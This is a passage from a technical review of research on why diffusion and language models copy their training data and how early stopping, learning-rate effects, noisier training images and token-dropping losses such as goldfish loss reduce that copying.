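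| Change | Onset of copying | Spread of copies, per presentation | Best quality before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images | later, in proportion to n | slower | better |
| More parameters | earlier | – | better |
| Larger batches | earlier, in proportion to B | about the same | worse |
| Higher learning rate | earlier, but less than in proportion | little effect | better |

Adding images or parameters improves quality, but more images delay copying while more parameters make it start earlier. A rule based only on the ratio of parameters to images would miss that both improve quality, because it treats a larger model like a smaller dataset.

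In Marion and Wu's runs, copying began after about the same number of presentations per image, whatever the batch size. This conflicts with a test in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, where batch size hardly changed the step at which small networks began to memorise. That test used plain gradient descent, whereas Marion and Wu used Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Small batches give noisier gradients, so Adam makes less progress per step with them. But if the gradients are mostly noise, progress per step grows only as the square root of the batch size. Going from 16 to 128 images per batch would then make copying begin in about a third as many steps, rather than the eighth that Marion and Wu's rule implies, so Adam probably explains only part of the conflict.

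A higher learning rate makes copying begin sooner, though by less than one would expect, and the images generated before then are better. The highest rate tested was already close to the point where training breaks down.

### Quality scores that don't reveal copying

In a run with 2,048 images and about 92 million parameters, Marion and Wu found that image quality improved, got worse and then improved again, which they call double descent. They had expected quality to improve until copying began and then decline. The pattern appeared in both FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of images along many random directions in a space of learned features. When quality got worse, the training loss was low, but the generated images as a group were far from real images.

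The cause of this double descent is unknown. Marion and Wu tested whether it arises because the network learns coarse structure before fine detail, but they found no meaningful pattern when they split the loss by noise level. Similar experiments on ImageNet showed no double descent, though Marion and Wu noticed it in the FID curves that Bonnaire and colleagues published for 1,024 faces. Pai and colleagues also saw quality worsen and then recover, but as the dataset grew rather than during a single training run. Because FID can rise and then fall again during training, a developer who stops at the first rise may stop too soon.

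The scores against training and test images also stayed almost the same, even as the model began copying its training data. This is because the two scores can differ by no more than the distance between the training and test sets. Suppose the sets are 2 apart. If a model's outputs are 10 from the training set, they must be between 8 and 12 from the test set. If the model copies the whole training set perfectly, its outputs are 0 from the training set and only 2 from the test set, which looks like an excellent score on new data.

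### Why a large learning rate can block copying

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a mode by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate and the eigenvalue λ measures how sharply the loss curves. Learning is slow when λ is tiny, but training can settle only where λ is at most 2/α. With α = 0.1, that limit is 20. If λ is 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and the error grows by half.

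Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to diffusion models in *Taking a Big Step*. At low noise, the empirical score bends sharply between training examples. For the training set of one black and one white pixel, the score's slope at σ = 0.5 is about −4 at each training pixel and +12 halfway between them. At σ = 0.1, the slopes are −100 and +9,900. A network that reproduces such bends sits in a narrow minimum of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot.

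A proof for one-dimensional data and networks with one hidden layer shows that, when the noise level σ is low enough, gradient descent cannot settle arbitrarily close to the empirical score unless the learning rate is below a threshold proportional to σ². Halving σ therefore cuts the threshold to a quarter.

In one experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units was trained on ten points in a plane. With a learning rate of 0.05, it generated points close to the training examples, but with a rate of 2, its outputs were spread more like the Gaussian distribution the examples came from. The runs at the lower rate lasted for more epochs, so the difference was not simply due to less training.

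The target distribution in that experiment was Gaussian, but the distribution of photographs is not. If a large learning rate makes the score too smooth, the score becomes close to linear, and the model can then generate only Gaussian data, with no edges or faces. Wu and colleagues therefore do not claim that a larger learning rate improves quality.

The theory predicts that a high learning rate reduces copying at the end of training. Marion and Wu's sweep supports this only loosely, because the benefit they measured was better images earlier in training, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not settle how dataset size affects copying, so it cannot replace the explanation for why larger datasets delay it. Many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which would weaken the protection when the model is closest to copying.

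### Networks that work on patches

A convolutional network, such as a U-Net, calculates each output pixel mostly from the surrounding patch of the image, and uses the same calculation at every position. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions.

Two four-pixel training images, one all black and one all white, show why the restrictions matter. An unrestricted denoiser that minimises the loss generates only those two images. A denoiser that processes each pixel independently moves each one towards black or white, so it can generate all 16 combinations, 14 of them new. Kamb and Ganguli's model therefore predicts that outputs are made of patches from the training images, with errors where distant parts of an image should match. The faces with mismatched parts in *Bigger Isn't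 Always Memorizing* look like errors of this kind.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoisers separate image from noise using wave-like patterns that follow the contours in each image, even for kinds of image where other patterns would work better. The denoisers should therefore work well on photographs, which suit these patterns, and less well on images that don't.

Researchers disagree about whether the network or the data makes denoising local. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the exact empirical denoiser and found the same local bias in several network designs. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* attributes locality to the images rather than to convolution. If that is right, a network without convolutions should also learn to denoise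 locally when trained on photographs.

*What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?* (2026) connects patches with the learning-rate argument. It proves that memorising is strictly harder for sparsely connected networks, where each neuron receives only a small part of the input, than for fully connected ones. It also reports that the same denoising loss can fail completely when the architecture changes.

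In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain a closely related case, in small networks that learn to predict a number from each input. In high dimensions, one straight cut can often separate a single example from all the others, so a neuron can respond to that example alone. Memorising it then adds little to the curvature of the loss. Small patches are harder to isolate because many images contain similar ones. A neuron that responds to one patch also responds to others, and giving it a large weight makes the minimum too sharply curved for gradient descent to settle in.

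This protection depends on the data. Liang and colleagues proved that if single cuts can isolate the patches too, a sparse network can fit every training example perfectly and still be stable. CIFAR-10 patches are tightly clustered and hard to isolate, which suggests that both sides of the dispute about locality have identified something necessary.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping requires no change to the network or the loss, and a developer can use the linear law to choose the stopping step. Suppose that in short runs the training and held-out losses separate after 12,000 steps with 1,000 images and after 24,000 steps with 2,000. With 10,000 images, the developer would expect them to separate at about 120,000 steps and could plan to stop at 100,000. The network, batch size and learning rate must be the same in all the runs, since each affects when the losses separate. Tracking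 the held-out loss in the full run is still worthwhile, though it can fail to reveal the copying of a few heavily duplicated images.

Stopping early can also prevent a model from learning the more complicated patterns in the data. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* measured this effect with an artificial grammar that builds strings in rounds, like the one used by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues. The last round's rules determine which symbols can appear next to each other, while the first round's rules connect distant parts of the string.

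The number of examples a diffusion model needs to learn a grammar grows with the depth of the rules. With v symbols and m alternative rules for each, learning the lowest ℓ levels takes roughly v × m^(ℓ+1) examples. For a grammar with 16 symbols, four rules per symbol and three levels, that is 256 examples for the lowest level, 1,024 for the lowest two and 4,096 for all three.

The team trained networks with about 400 million parameters on strings from this grammar and checked 1,024 outputs at a time for copies and broken rules. With 4,096 or 16,384 training strings, the share of invalid outputs fell below 15% before copying began. With fewer than 4,096 training strings, that share fell only as copying began, so the fully valid outputs were mostly copies.

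An early-stopped model can still learn part of a deeper grammar. Learning all of a grammar with five levels and three rules per symbol takes about 12,000 examples, but the model had only 1,024. Before it started copying, it learned the lowest two levels, for which 432 examples are enough. Its outputs followed the rules of the fourth and fifth levels only after copying had begun.

No stopping point helps in that case. Before copying begins, the outputs are new but make sense only locally, and with more training they make sense only because they are copies. Early stopping helps when the dataset is large enough for the model to learn the deep rules before it starts copying, as it was with 16,384 strings from the simpler grammar. Nobody knows how many examples that takes for photographs, and the change is probably more gradual there because natural images do not have cleanly separated levels.

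### Training on noisier images

Another approach hides the clean images from the part of training that determines what a picture will show. In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) split training at a chosen noise level. Below that level, the network trains on clean images as usual. Above it, the network trains only on one noisy version of each image, made before training starts, with more noise added at each step. They adjust the loss so the network still learns to estimate a clean image.

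It is essential to make the noisy version only once, because ordinary training adds fresh noise to the same image every time, and averaging 100 such versions reduces the noise to a tenth. With a single version, the network can at worst memorise a noisy picture, which does not contain enough information to recover the original. The final, low-noise part of generation can still copy fine details such as texture.

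Shah and colleagues tuned the dividing point so that image quality roughly matched or beat that of ordinary training, then counted outputs that a feature-comparison network scored as near-exact copies:

| Training set | FID, ordinary | FID, noisier | Copies, ordinary | Copies, noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 images | 25.1 | 23.9 | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 43.4% | 26.3% |
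| CIFAR-10, 3,000 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Faces, 300 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| Faces, 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| Faces, 3,000 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.46% | 0.42% |

The method removed many copies without worsening FID, but with 3,000 images there were hardly any copies to remove. The copying threshold differs between the two collections, so figures can be compared only within a collection. On CIFAR-10, quality was worse with 3,000 images than with 1,000 under both methods, which resembles the dip in quality that Pai and colleagues found where copying stops.

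Training on noisy images alone reduces copying further but harms image quality. With 300 faces, it cut the copying rate to 10.6% and raised FID to 27.9.

The method does little to reduce copying linked to captions. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the method lowered the average similarity between outputs and their nearest training images only from 0.378 to 0.373. An existing technique aimed at captions lowered similarity to 0.208 but worsened FID from 18.2 to 21.4. Using both gave a similarity of 0.192 and an FID of 20.7.

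They also give a theoretical reason why memorising at high noise should be unnecessary, based on Feldman's argument about rare types. Under heavy noise, a hairless cat and a furry one look much the same, so memorising the rare one brings little benefit. Their analysis treats each type of image as a Gaussian cluster and shows that clusters that are distinct at low noise merge at high noise. They do not prove that the complete method prevents copying, and it offers no privacy guarantee.

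### Leaving tokens out of the loss

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) trains language models with a fixed share of the tokens, such as one in four, left out of the loss. The model still receives those tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it begins to reproduce a training passage, it must predict each omitted token from general patterns in language, and one wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

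In the paper's example, a model that gives every token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens correctly 77% of the time. If training omitted a third of the tokens and the model gives those a probability of 0.95, the chance falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method mainly prevents long copies.

The same tokens must be missing every time a passage appears. If they were chosen at random each time, a model that trained on the passage many times would eventually learn all of it. Hans and colleagues therefore use the 13 preceding tokens to determine whether to omit each token, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps, even on web pages with different headings. A near-duplicate with small changes in wording can have different gaps, so the model may learn some of the missing tokens from it.

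To test the method under extreme conditions, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 100 times on each of 100 Wikipedia articles. The model could recite 84 of the articles when trained with the ordinary loss but none when the loss left out one token in four, although it still reproduced fragments. In a more realistic test, they used the method to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. The model's continuations of those passages overlapped with the originals about as much as continuations from a model that had never trained on them.

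The main drawback is extra training. A model that skips a quarter of its tokens must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion, a third more. Hans and colleagues found that, with this extra training, the model predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model. Even without it, the two models showed no consistent difference on standard tests of ability.

The model still retains information about the training passages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a membership test based on the loss identified over 95% of them in the ordinary model, but under 10% when a third or a quarter of the tokens were missing. A test that also considered how well each passage compresses identified over 60% even with those tokens missing.

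Larger models give similar results. *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued the training of models with 70 and 405 billion parameters and left out half the tokens. Exact recitation fell to about the level of text outside the additional training set, though it rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already learned the missing tokens from Wikipedia in its original training. *Apertus* (2025) inserted repeated book excerpts into the main training data of a family of open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models' continuations were no closer to an excerpt than unrelated books are, however often the excerpt appeared. The rest of the corpus may have contributed to this by diluting the excerpts.

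### A "largely resolved" question?

Marion and Wu think early stopping and the linear law have "largely resolved" the question of why large diffusion models rarely copy their training data. They had trouble finding any setup in which a model first produced good images and then began copying within a reasonable training budget. Models trained on very small datasets copied and produced poor images, while those trained on large datasets produced good images and did not copy.

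Researchers who stress capacity could answer that it limits copying at full scale, along with training time. An image model with a billion parameters and 2 billion training images has half a parameter per image. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, it could store less than 2 bits about each image on average, so it could never copy most of its training set, however long it trained. Marion and Wu's point that standard networks have enough capacity is convincing for CIFAR-10 but does not apply to a dataset of that size.

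Researchers who study architecture raise a different objection, that a delay in copying does not explain why the images are good before copying begins, and that the same loss can fail with another network. Marion and Wu used only U-Nets, so their sweeps cannot separate the effect of the network's design from that of training time.

Marion and Wu would accept much of this, since they want researchers to shift from asking why models don't copy to asking what models learn before they can copy. They ask for a score that reflects both novelty and fidelity, and for a theory of how learning rate and batch size affect models during training rather than at its end. They also suggest testing text-to-image models on prompts for things that aren't in the training data, so that a good picture could not be a copy.
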